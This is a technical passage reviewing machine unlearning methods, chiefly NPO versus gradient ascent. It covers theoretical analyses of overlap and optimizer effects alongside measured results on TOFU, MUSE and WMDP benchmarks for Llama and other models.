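Forget and retain texts unavoidably overlap because they share grammar, sentence templates and general knowledge. In graphs, the forget and retain data are even more closely connected. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization*, used NPO to make a graph neural network forget some of the links in DBLP, a network of computer-science publications. As the probabilities of the forgotten links fell, those of the retained links fell too. The retained probabilities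 stayed stable when the links to be forgotten had a large influence on the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues argue that NPO should damage the retain set slowly because W is small, but they don't prove a rate, and in their first experiment overlap still lowered the probabilities of the retained links.

### A formula for the remaining gap

Zhao and colleagues derive how overlap affects the final model when training includes a retain loss. They start with linear regression, where the model's output is the inner product of input and parameters and the loss is half the squared error. There are n training examples in all, and the rows of X_r and X_f are the retain and forget inputs. The retain objective includes a small penalty, (μ/2)‖θ‖², which keeps the parameters from growing. Its curvature is

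H = (1/n) X_rᵀX_r + μI

H is large in directions that many retained examples use and small in directions that few of them use. For any set of inputs X_a, the leverage matrix is

K_af = X_a H⁻¹ X_fᵀ

Each entry of K_af measures how much a push on one forget example changes the output on one input in X_a. Dividing by H makes this influence large when the two inputs share a direction that the retained data barely constrain.

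Two cases of this matrix matter most. Forget self-leverage, K_ff, uses the forget inputs as X_a and measures how distinctive they are and how they influence one another. Retain cross-leverage, K_rf, measures how changes aimed at the forget set affect retained outputs.

Let e be the list of the retrained model's errors on the forget examples, and let ρ be the weight on the forget term, so that a larger ρ means more emphasis on forgetting. After GA with a retain loss has converged, its outputs differ from the retrained model's by

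gap on X_a = (ρ/n) K_af (I − (ρ/n) K_ff)⁻¹ e

The inverse amplifies the errors, and K_af carries them to other inputs. The formula holds only if ρ/n times the largest eigenvalue of K_ff is below 1. Otherwise the forget term outweighs the retain term in some direction, and the objective has no minimum.

For NPO, Zhao and colleagues put the examples' weights on the diagonal of a matrix D:

gap on X_a = (ρ/n) K_af (I − (ρ/n) D K_ff)⁻¹ D e

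The weights therefore reduce both the errors and their amplification. With one forget example, K_ff is a single number k. Writing a for ρk/n, the gap on that example is aW/(1 − aW) times its error:

| a | GA (W = 1) | NPO, W = 0.5 | NPO, W = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

If K_af for some retained input is a fifth of k, its gap is a fifth of the value in the table.

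With a positive W, the gap is zero only if the retrained model makes no errors on the forget set. W is positive at the retrained model, so NPO would still lower the probability of the forget answers there, with a strength that depends on β. In the experiments on removing a digit class, the retrained model's forget loss was about 4.4. If the original model's loss was close to zero, R at the retrained model is about −4.4, which gives a W of 0.78 for β = 0.1 and 0.02 for β = 1. A larger β should therefore bring the final model closer to the retrained one in this task, if training converges to the stationary point near the retrained model.

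The formula for NPO is less exact than the one for GA because Zhao and colleagues freeze each W at its value in the retrained model, although W changes with the parameters during training. Freezing W is reasonable if the final model is very close to the retrained one, but it leaves out any further shrinking of W. For neural networks, they also approximate the network as linear near the retrained model, replacing each input with the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters.

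### Testing the formula

To test the approximation, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST handwritten digits and another on features a larger network had extracted from CIFAR-10 photographs. They started from the retrained model and found the nearby stationary point of each method. For GA with a retain loss, NPO and SimNPO, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the logits was at least 0.89 on forget data and 0.72 on retain data. The predicted sizes were less accurate. With a random forget set on MNIST, the error in NPO's predicted gap was 31% of the gap's size on forget data and 77% on retain data.

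Unlearning starts from the original model, however, and may not reach the stationary point that the formula describes. In one MNIST trial, Zhao and colleagues started from the original model and ran GA with a retain loss. The run converged to a different stationary point, where the formula's predictions were almost uncorrelated with the actual gaps.

The full matrices are too large to compute for a language model, so Zhao and colleagues computed approximate leverage scores for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, using the original model before unlearning. They then checked how well the scores ranked individual questions by the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' losses. After NPO, the rank correlation on retained questions was 0.49 for the 1% task and 0.26 for the 5% task, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. On forget questions it was about zero for the 1% task and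 0.21 for the 5% task. On the 1% task, the unlearned model differed from the retrained model 3.7 times as much on the quarter of retained questions with the highest scores as on the quarter with the lowest.

This is modest evidence that overlap affects which retained answers NPO damages. Simpler scores, such as a question's loss or the length of its gradient, predicted the damage about as well as the leverage scores did, and the leverage scores did not predict how large the damage was.

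### When forgetting should change almost nothing

Overlap can also make the first step go in the wrong direction. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove this for logistic regression with gradient ascent on the forget set and gradient descent on the retain set, but they do not analyze NPO. They also bound the gap between the retrained model's accuracy on a random forget set and its accuracy on new data. With 400 examples in the forget set, the chance of a gap of 10 percentage points or more is below 0.1%.

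Their regression example simplifies the logistic loss to e^(−w) for a single parameter w, which is higher when correct predictions are more confident. Suppose 90 of 100 training examples are in the retain set and 10 are in the forget set. The parameter affects 20 of the retain examples and 2 of the forget examples, all of which favor a higher w. With a penalty of (0.01/2)w², their formulas give the first three values below. The NPO values come from multiplying the forget gradient by W, with the exponential loss in place of −log π_θ.

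| Model | w |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.271 |
| Retrained | 2.278 |
| GA with retain loss | 0.90 |
| NPO with retain loss, β = 0.1 | 0.96 |
| NPO with retain loss, β = 1 | 1.22 |

Retraining without the forget examples barely changes w, because the retained examples support the same prediction. Gradient ascent lowers w substantially. NPO's first step is the same as gradient ascent's, so it also moves w away from the retrained model's value. The shrinking weight NPO puts on the gradient limits this error but cannot reverse it. The same could happen in a language model when a forget answer contains a fact that many retained texts also state.

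NPO's weight W could make more of a difference in another of the paper's examples, where four identical training points share one location and the request is to forget two of them. Under GA with a retain loss, the two forget points exactly cancel the two retained ones, so the location stops influencing the model. The best decision boundary then moves and misclassifies the retained points. With NPO and a log loss, the net influence of the four points would be proportional to 2(1 − W). This is zero at the start but becomes positive once their probability falls, so the retained points regain some influence. With a small β, that happens only after a large fall in probability.

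*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* studies the same conflict near the original model. It measures overlap by coherence, which is how closely the directions of high curvature line up across examples. When coherence is high, descent on the retain set cancels much of the ascent on the forget set, and the model stays near its starting point. Random variation between training batches makes it easier for the model to leave when coherence is low. The paper derives thresholds for both outcomes when the forget term has a fixed weight, and simulations closely matched them. It counts leaving the starting point as successful unlearning, but a model that collapses also leaves that point.

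The thresholds should apply to NPO too, because it is almost identical to GA near the starting point. The analysis assumes that every example's gradient is zero in the original model. After a small displacement d, the gradient is then proportional to d, while R and therefore W change only in proportion to d², so W stays at 1 to first order. NPO's advantage appears only further from the starting point, so it cannot be seen in this kind of analysis.

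The paper also bounds coherence in a two-layer convolutional network. When each example is mostly its own random noise, the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal and coherence is lower than when a strong common signal dominates. By analogy, a memorized phone number may fit the theorem's assumptions better than a fact that many texts support.

### AdamW and the shrinking gradient

The theorem assumes that each step is proportional to the gradient, so that when W shrinks the gradient, the step shrinks too. Zhang and colleagues' TOFU runs used AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a measure of its recent size. For a parameter with gradient g, AdamW keeps two running averages:

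m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + 10^−8)

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and the constants are the usual settings. (AdamW also pulls each parameter slightly toward zero. At Zhang and colleagues' settings, this changes a parameter by only a few millionths of its value over 70 steps.)

If every gradient in a run were 100 times smaller, m̂ and √v̂ would both be 100 times smaller and the steps would be practically the same. Without a retain loss, the factor 2/β in the NPO loss therefore makes almost no difference under AdamW.

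W shrinks during the run, however, and v changes slowly because each step keeps 99.9% of its previous value. Suppose a parameter's gradient is 1 for ten steps and then drops to 0.01. The sizes of the later steps, relative to the first ten, are:

| Steps since the gradient fell | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 13% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 1% | About 100% |

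In a short run, AdamW's denominator still reflects the large early gradients, so most of the slowdown remains. TOFU's 5% task has 200 questions, so ten epochs at a batch size of 32 take 60 to 70 steps. At step 70, the oldest squared gradient still has 93% as much weight in v as the newest. In a run of several thousand steps, the denominator shrinks to match the smaller gradients, and the step returns to its original size.

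The effect on the drift rate can be worked out in the straight-line model, where W is close to 2e^(−βs) once the drift s is large. Let η be the distance AdamW moves per step when the gradient is constant, and suppose the steps settle at a fraction r of this distance. Each step then multiplies the gradient by e^(−βηr). Summing the squared gradients in v gives

r² = 1 − 2000βηr

This equation has a positive solution that does not depend on time, so the steps stop shrinking and the drift becomes linear again. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.01, r is 0.41, so NPO eventually drifts at 41% of GA's speed. A higher learning rate lowers this percentage but not NPO's speed, which approaches 1/(2000β) per step as the learning rate grows, or 5 units per 1,000 steps for β = 0.1. The drift stays linear until √v̂ falls to about 10^−8, after which the small constant in the denominator dominates and the steps shrink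 with the gradient.

AdamW can undo only the shrinking that is common to all of a parameter's gradients. If W is 0.01 for one forget example and 1 for another, the first still contributes little to a batch that contains both, so NPO still weights examples differently.

Zhang and colleagues' runs fit the short-run calculation. NPO and GA used the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, yet on the 10% task the KL divergence on the forget set settled only under NPO. This evidence is indirect because the divergence measures changes in the model's answers, not the size of its updates. The learning rate also fell steadily after the first epoch, so a run of 70 steps moved the parameters about as far as 35 steps at the full rate would have. The runs were too short to test whether NPO's drift eventually becomes linear under AdamW.

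### How the retain gradient takes over

The theorem doesn't include a retain loss, but most practical runs do, and a retain loss works better when the forget gradient fades. In the straight-line model, the retain loss could protect a retained answer only by stopping the forgetting, but in the full linear classifier it can also change the parameters in directions that the forget input does not use.

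Take a forget input and a retained input, each of length 1, with an overlap of 0.2. Once the forget answer is improbable, the forget term lowers the retained answer's log-odds at a speed of 0.2W. The retain loss raises them at λ(1 − p′), where p′ is the retained answer's probability. The two balance when

1 − p′ = 0.2W/λ

which gives these probabilities for the retained answer:

| λ | GA | NPO when W = 0.5 | NPO when W = 0.1 |
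|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 0.1 | Falls toward 0 | Falls toward 0 | 80% |

GA's push stays constant, so the retained answer either settles at a reduced probability or keeps falling. Under NPO, the probability at which it settles rises as W shrinks, so the model can relearn an answer it lost earlier in the run. The forget answer keeps losing probability under both methods, and with λ = 1 the retain loss slows this decline by only 4%. If the inputs overlapped much more, relearning the retained answer would also restore more of the forget answer. W would then rise, and NPO would again push the forget answer's probability down more strongly.

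The calculation is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' simulation, in which adding a retain loss stabilized NPO but not GA. However, the retain loss repairs only abilities that the retain data exercise. It does not repair an ability that overlaps only with the forget set, however small W becomes.

The retain loss also reduces the problem with AdamW. Suppose a parameter's forget gradient is W, while its retain gradient varies from batch to batch around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then √v̂ cannot fall much below 0.5, even in a long run. When W drops from 1 to 0.01, the forget term's average contribution to a step drops from 0.89 to 0.02 of the full step size. Without the retain gradient, that contribution would eventually return to the full step size.

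### Depth

Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the logits are linear in the parameters. How each update affects each example then depends on the inner products between inputs, which stay fixed during training. In a deep network, the corresponding inner products are between gradients, which change as the parameters change.

Even two layers can change GA's rate. Let two parameters u and v both start at 1, and let log π_θ(y|x) = −uv. The gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other, so GA makes both grow exponentially. The fall in the answer's log-probability since the start is:

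| Time | GA, one layer | GA, two layers | NPO, one layer, β = 0.1 | NPO, two layers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 22,025 | 4.4 | 36 |
| 10 | 10 | 485 million | 7.9 | 48 |

NPO still drifts roughly logarithmically in the two-layer case, because W shrinks exponentially, which more than offsets the gradient's growth. Its early drift is much larger than in the one-layer case, though. The example shows that drift can stay roughly logarithmic in a nonlinear model, but it doesn't prove that it will in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The square-root bound, which follows from the loss being bounded below, holds at any depth under gradient flow, but it is much weaker than a logarithmic bound.

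Existing proofs for nonlinear networks mostly concern GA. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call extending their results to multi-layer networks "technically challenging". *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) analyzes GA exactly in a small quadratic network, but does not analyze NPO. Its data contain a shortcut feature that predicts every label, and a second feature, the product of two inputs, that predicts the labels in the retain set and the opposite labels in the forget set. The second feature cancels out in the full data, so the original model learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set, which can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the data, relies mainly on the second feature.

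Dolgova and colleagues prove that GA eventually reaches the retrained model's balance between the shortcut and the second feature, but that this can take almost as long as retraining. Their time bound also applies to NPO. By symmetry, all the forget examples always have the same loss, so they share the same weight W, which never exceeds 1. NPO therefore follows GA's path and takes at least as long to reach the same point. Slow drift is a disadvantage in this network because the model has to move far from its starting point to match the retrained model.

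## Measured results on language models

Zhang and colleagues first tested NPO on a language model in 2024, using TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors for five epochs, then ran each unlearning method for ten epochs with AdamW, a learning rate of 10^−5, a batch size of 32 and five random seeds. Ten epochs take roughly 20 steps on the 1% task, 70 on the 5% task and 130 on the 10% task. The claim that NPO prevents catastrophic collapse in language models started with these runs, on a model that is now old. NPO did worse in many later studies, which used different settings, models and texts.

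### The original TOFU tests

On the 1% task, gradient ascent (GA) reached its best forget quality at the sixth step, with or without a retain loss, and then declined steeply. Some older methods passed the 0.05 threshold on this task, and NPO came close to a perfect score. On the 5% task, only versions of NPO passed. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that both passed and kept most of the model's utility. GA's forget quality peaked below 0.05 on both larger tasks and then fell to tiny values, while NPO's rose for several epochs and leveled off.

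Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at the epoch where each had its highest forget quality, so GA did not fail merely because it ran too long. However, they scored the model after every step only on the 1% task. On the larger tasks they scored it once per epoch, or about every 7 or 13 steps, so they could have missed a good phase of GA if it lasted only a few steps.

The KL divergence on the forget set grew very large under gradient ascent (GA) but leveled off under NPO. The NPO paper therefore concluded that this divergence is a poor quantity to maximize, although some earlier unlearning methods had maximized it. In the paper's simulations too, the models that best balanced forgetting and retention had a fairly large divergence, but not an extreme one.

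On the 10% task, a moderate retain weight unexpectedly improved forget quality as well as model utility. The suggested explanation is that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the specific facts. The result is a fluent sentence with the wrong name or place, which is roughly what a retrained model would write.

### Forgetting half of the data or more

Zhang and colleagues also tested larger forget sets. NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass the threshold at 20% and 30%. At 50% its forget quality was about 0.001, still far better than the other methods achieved. Raising the retain weight to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05 at 50%, and a weight of 12 brought it above 0.05 at 90%. Model utility was above 0.55 in both cases. Under AdamW, a retain weight of 12 is equivalent to cutting the forget weight to a twelfth.

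Zhang and colleagues tuned the weights only for NPO, so the runs don't show that GA would fail with equally careful tuning. For the larger forget sets, they computed forget quality on the questions of the standard 10% task as a proxy, which further weakens the results.

The utility score at 90% is also harder to interpret because the 400 questions left in the retain set are the same 400 that TOFU reserves for measuring utility. The retain loss therefore trains the model directly on the questions behind three of the nine utility scores. If each step uses as many retained questions as forget questions, ten epochs over the 3,600 forget questions include 90 passes over the retained ones. A model could keep these answers by constantly relearning them, even if unlearning kept damaging them.

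### Total collapse and partial loss

A fall in utility to zero is a total collapse, while a fall from 0.62 to 0.57 is a partial loss. Several studies have repeated the 5% task, and their utility scores fall into both groups:

| Study and model | Before unlearning | GA alone | NPO alone | GA with retain term | NPO with retain term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 0.62 | 0.00 | – | 0.56 | 0.57 |
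| Zhou and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Llama-2-7B | 0.63 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Phi-1.5 | 0.52 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.38 |

(The retain term is the ordinary retain loss in the first three rows and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set in the last two. The studies seem to compute utility somewhat differently, so the scores are best compared within a row.)

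Models trained with GA alone collapsed completely in every run. NPO alone did no better on the 3-billion-parameter model and only slightly better on the 7-billion-parameter one. Zhou and colleagues used a β of 0.1, ten epochs and the same learning rate as the original study, so the settings were not unusually harsh. The model still lost nearly all its measured utility, even though the NPO loss was bounded below and the weight W could shrink.

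With a retain term, NPO lost only part of its utility. GA with an ordinary retain loss also avoided total collapse, and in Fan and colleagues' runs its utility was only 0.01 below NPO's. NPO's advantage is clearest in the last two rows, where the penalty on changed predictions did not prevent GA from collapsing. In these comparisons, whether a model collapses depends at least as much on the retain term as on the choice between GA and NPO.

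The length of the run also matters. On the 1% task, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* trained for only about 15 steps. GA with the penalty had a utility of 0.54 and a forget quality of 0.58, compared with 0.62 and 0.27 for NPO. GA came closer to the retrained model on the forget set but lost more utility.

Forget quality can be high even in a collapsed model. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, NPO alone scored 0.96 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.63 on the 3-billion-parameter one, where utility was zero. The test compares only truth ratios on the forget set, which can have the right distribution even when the model no longer writes sensible text. Adding the retain loss restored utility but lowered forget quality to 0.22 on both models. By contrast, in Zhang and colleagues' runs on the 10% task, a moderate retain weight improved both scores.

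### Why two studies of the same task disagree

Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.79 for NPO on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* reports −9.96 on a logarithmic scale for the same task and model. Part of the apparently enormous disagreement comes from the scale, which uses natural logarithms rather than base 10.

Results on the 1% task show that the paper's scores are natural logarithms of p-values. With 40 questions, the largest gap between the two models' truth-ratio curves must be a multiple of 1/40, so the test can give only certain p-values. A gap of 7/40 gives a p-value of 0.5786, whose natural logarithm is −0.547, exactly the score the paper lists for GA. The NPO score of −9.96 therefore means a p-value of about 0.00005, not 10^−10.

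Converting the p-values back into gaps shows the difference more clearly. With 200 questions, a model passes the threshold if the largest gap is below about 0.14. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, the gap was 0.40 before unlearning and 0.23 after NPO, so the model either moved less than half of the way to the retrained one or overshot it. Fan and colleagues' score corresponds to a gap of about 0.065, so their model ended up close to the retrained one.

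The runs differed in several settings:

| | Fan and colleagues | *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* |
|---|---|---|
| Retain term | Ordinary retain loss | Penalty on changed predictions |
| β | Search from 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Epochs | Up to 20 | 5 |
| Forget quality | 0.79 | 0.00005 |
| Model utility | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The larger β could explain much of the gap. A memorized 20-token answer needs a log-ratio of about −38 to reach the retrained model's level, and at that point W is about 0.04 for β = 0.1 but only about 10^−8 for β = 0.5. With β = 0.5, W falls to 0.1 when the average token probability is still about 0.74. NPO's gradient is then weak for the rest of the decrease, and five epochs allow few steps to complete it.

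The studies also selected their models differently. Fan and colleagues searched over β, the retain weight and the number of epochs for the best-performing model, so their score is close to the best NPO can do on this test. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* used extraction strength to tune its methods. Zhou and colleagues fixed β at 0.1, trained for ten epochs and scored 0.22, between the other two.

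A second apparent conflict concerns the damage. Model utility fell only from 0.63 to 0.53 in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, but extraction strength on the retained answers fell from 0.83 to 0.17. Fan and colleagues' detailed scores explain how both can be true:

| Score after NPO on the 5% task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Retained authors: word overlap | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Retained authors: probability | 0.99 | 0.51 |
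| Real authors: word overlap | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Real authors: probability | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| World facts: word overlap | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| World facts: probability | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The model lost about half of its knowledge of the retained invented authors but almost none of its knowledge of the real world, and some real-world scores rose. Utility is the harmonic mean of the scores, so a rise from 0.43 to 0.50 in one offsets much of a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 in another. If the three scores on retained authors had not changed, utility would have risen from 0.62 to 0.66. Instead it fell to 0.57, which looks like mild damage.

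Extraction strength is stricter because it depends on exact text. A 20-token answer has a total probability of 0.82 when the average token probability is 0.99, but only about one in 700,000 when the average is 0.51. The two studies therefore agree more than they appear to from their headline numbers. Even the better-tuned NPO run, which kept the model usable, badly damaged its memory of the data most similar to the forget set.

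### News articles and the Harry Potter books

TOFU answers are a sentence or two long, and the data come to about 0.15 million tokens. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real texts, with 0.8 million tokens of BBC news (News) and about 1.1 million tokens from the Harry Potter books (Books). The retain set for News is other BBC articles chosen at random, and the one for Books is fan-wiki pages about the series.

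The benchmark measures verbatim memory by giving the model the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the original. It measures knowledge with questions that GPT-4 wrote about the texts. Both scores measure word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on 7-billion-parameter models and found that NPO was especially effective at removing memorized material but sharply reduced utility.

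Two later studies report these scores for knowledge of the retain set:

| | News, Fan and colleagues | News, Zhou and colleagues | Books, Fan and colleagues | Books, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 54.3 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| Retrained model | 53.8 | 55.3 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| GA alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO alone | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| GA with retain loss | 28.2 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
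| NPO with retain loss | 37.6 | 42.4 | 23.7 | 10.6 |

NPO alone collapsed as completely as GA alone. With a retain loss, NPO beat GA in all four columns, by a large margin in most of them. The model still lost between a fifth and a third of its retained knowledge on News, and on Books it lost 65% in one study and 85% in the other. The wiki pages share their characters, places and plots with the books, so updates aimed at the books are likely to damage the retained answers too. Books also has half as much retain text as forget text, whereas News has twice as much.

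On News, NPO removed surprisingly little factual knowledge despite the damage it did. Fan and colleagues' NPO run lowered the score for verbatim memory from 58.3 to 2.5, far below the retrained model's 20.8. But knowledge of the forget articles fell only from 62.9 to 56.9, compared with 33.3 for the retrained model. The model lost a larger share of the knowledge it should have kept than of the knowledge it should have lost. Zhou and colleagues' run did better, reducing knowledge of the forget articles to 45.0.

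Suppressing the exact wording this strongly also makes the deleted text detectable. Lee and colleagues run a membership inference attack, which uses the model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. Their privacy score compares the attack's success on the unlearned and retrained models. Zero means the two match, a large negative value means too little forgetting, and a large positive value means the loss on the forget texts has become suspiciously high. On News, the score was −99 before unlearning, 109 after NPO with a retain loss, and 108 after GA with a retain loss. Someone with access to the losses could still pick out the deleted articles, because the model assigns them a much lower probability than ordinary unseen news.

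These runs may not have tested the same loss. *OpenUnlearning* notes that the existing code for TOFU and MUSE implements NPO with different formulas, and Fan and colleagues followed each benchmark's own version. Even a small change in the formula can have a large effect on long texts. For a 2,048-token passage with β = 0.1, if the log-ratio is summed over all the tokens, W falls to 0.1 once each token has become 1.4% less probable on average. If the code averages over tokens instead, the average log-probability per token has to fall by 29 before W gets that low. NPO would then behave almost like GA for the whole run, which could explain a total collapse.

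### Repeated requests

Deletion requests can arrive at different times. Lee and colleagues give the example of two requests under European law, made 31 days apart, that a company can't combine because each has to be completed within 30 days. They simulated this with four successive requests, each covering about 0.8 million tokens of news. Under NPO, utility fell with each request. Fan and colleagues repeated the test and found that SimNPO forgot more and preserved more than NPO after every request.

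The logarithmic drift rate within each request offers little protection here, because each request brings new examples whose weights start near 1. Total drift can therefore grow linearly with the number of requests. In the straight-line model with β = 0.1, one request produces a drift of 29.0 in time 100. Four such requests produce a drift of 116 if they push in the same direction, or 58 if their directions are at right angles. A single run of time 400 would produce a drift of 43.4.

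*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reported a better result for NPO in the sequential test. It combined NPO with a KL penalty computed on text from the model's pretraining data, whereas Lee and colleagues had used the benchmark's smaller retain set. Both NPO and the paper's own method then preserved utility well through all four requests. The original study did not specify when to stop unlearning for each request, so the paper chose its own number of steps, which may also differ between the two tests. Still, much of the damage in the first test may have come from a retain set that was too narrow.

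### Newer models and doubts about the scores

NPO still lowers utility in newer models. Zhou and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B model kept a utility of 0.60 only with a retain loss, and utility fell to near zero in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Yin and colleagues tested in 2026. In Fan and colleagues' runs on Zephyr-7B, NPO reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 26%, about chance for four options, and lowered the MMLU score by about as much as in *Unlearners Can Lie*.

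*OpenUnlearning* is the broadest attempt to compare the methods under the same conditions. It combines nine methods and 16 evaluation measures in one code base covering TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. SimNPO ranked first in a comparison of eight methods on ten measures, though the paper notes limitations in the ranking procedure.

The paper also tests the measures themselves. For the 10% TOFU task, the researchers trained 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on data containing the forget-set facts and 30 on similar data without them. A good measure should give the first group higher scores. The researchers report this as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second. Word overlap had an AUC of 0.79, where chance is 0.5. A model can match much of a reference answer without knowing the fact in it, or know the fact but phrase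 it differently.

Many of the scores above, including all the MUSE knowledge scores, are based on word overlap. A fall from 54 to 0 still clearly indicates collapse, but a difference of a few points between two methods is weak evidence that one removed more knowledge.

### What the model writes instead

In the samples that Zhang and colleagues published, models trained using NPO with a retain loss gave fluent but wrong answers to questions from the forget set and correct answers to other questions. The models trained to answer "I don't know" also gave that reply to common-sense questions.

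Fan and colleagues' samples from the 5% task are less reassuring, even though their NPO model had a forget quality of 0.79 on that task. When asked for the full name of an author born in Beijing, the model wrote over and over that the name was not disclosed. Other answers had stray German words, such as "Hinweis" and "Unterscheidung", in the middle of English text. For a question about an author's writing style, the model repeated the word "running". SimNPO gave much the same reply to that question but did not insert stray German words.

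These faults hardly affect forget quality, because the test uses the probabilities of prepared answers, not the text the model generates. Someone who read the model's own answers could easily tell it from a retrained model, although the test showed no clear difference.

The samples also include two questions for which Fan and colleagues judged that NPO's answer still had the same key meaning as the original. The same run had therefore forgotten some answers so thoroughly that the text broke down, while barely forgetting others. This fits the uneven forgetting they found across answers that differed in length and in how strongly the model had memorized them.

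### Where the probability goes

NPO lowers the probability of the forget answer without specifying a replacement, so that probability moves to other outputs. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* discusses an explanation by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland (2025). When a training step lowers the probability of one output, most of the freed probability goes to outputs that were already likely, an effect they call squeezing.

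The cause is the softmax gradient described earlier, which raises each competing token's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the forgotten token is already near zero, three others have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the steps act directly on the scores with a step size of 1:

| Further GA steps | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
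| 1 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

These steps aren't needed for forgetting, but they turn a mild preference for token A into near certainty. If the same token leads at many positions in a text, the model will start to repeat it. NPO multiplies each step by W, so when W is 0.1, ten NPO steps do about as much as one GA step. This slows the squeezing but doesn't change which tokens gain probability. A retain loss can change that, because it pulls the model toward sensible continuations.

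Squeezing describes a single training step. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* introduced endpoint probing to test whether NPO keeps pushing toward the same replacement throughout training. The researchers ran NPO on TOFU's 5% task with Llama-3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, using β = 0.1, 70 steps and no retain loss. They took the final model's answers to rephrased forget questions as the "endpoints". They then tested, at checkpoints saved every ten steps, whether the NPO update would make those answers more probable.

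Like the G-effect, the probing score is a dot product, here between the gradient of the NPO loss and the gradient of L_end, the ordinary prediction loss on the endpoint answers. A positive score means an NPO step moves the model toward those answers. The paper bases its claim of a stable target on the scores being positive at every checkpoint for both models.

Part of this result follows from the method. The final model gives its own most likely answers a high probability, almost certainly higher than the original model did. L_end therefore has to fall between the start and the end of training, and since NPO was the only loss, its scores should be positive on balance. The experiment also shows that the model did not move in one direction and later turn back. This is not true of every training method. In the same paper, PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, had scores close to zero and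 slightly negative.

A stable target may also be a bad one. If a model ends up repeating a single word, and each update makes that word a little more probable, the scores will be positive throughout. This could plausibly happen here, since Zhou and colleagues ran NPO without a retain loss on a Llama-3.2 model of the same size, with the same β, task and number of epochs, and its utility fell to zero. Endpoint probing can show that NPO moves the model steadily toward something, but telling whether that is a retrained model or collapse requires examining the model's answers.
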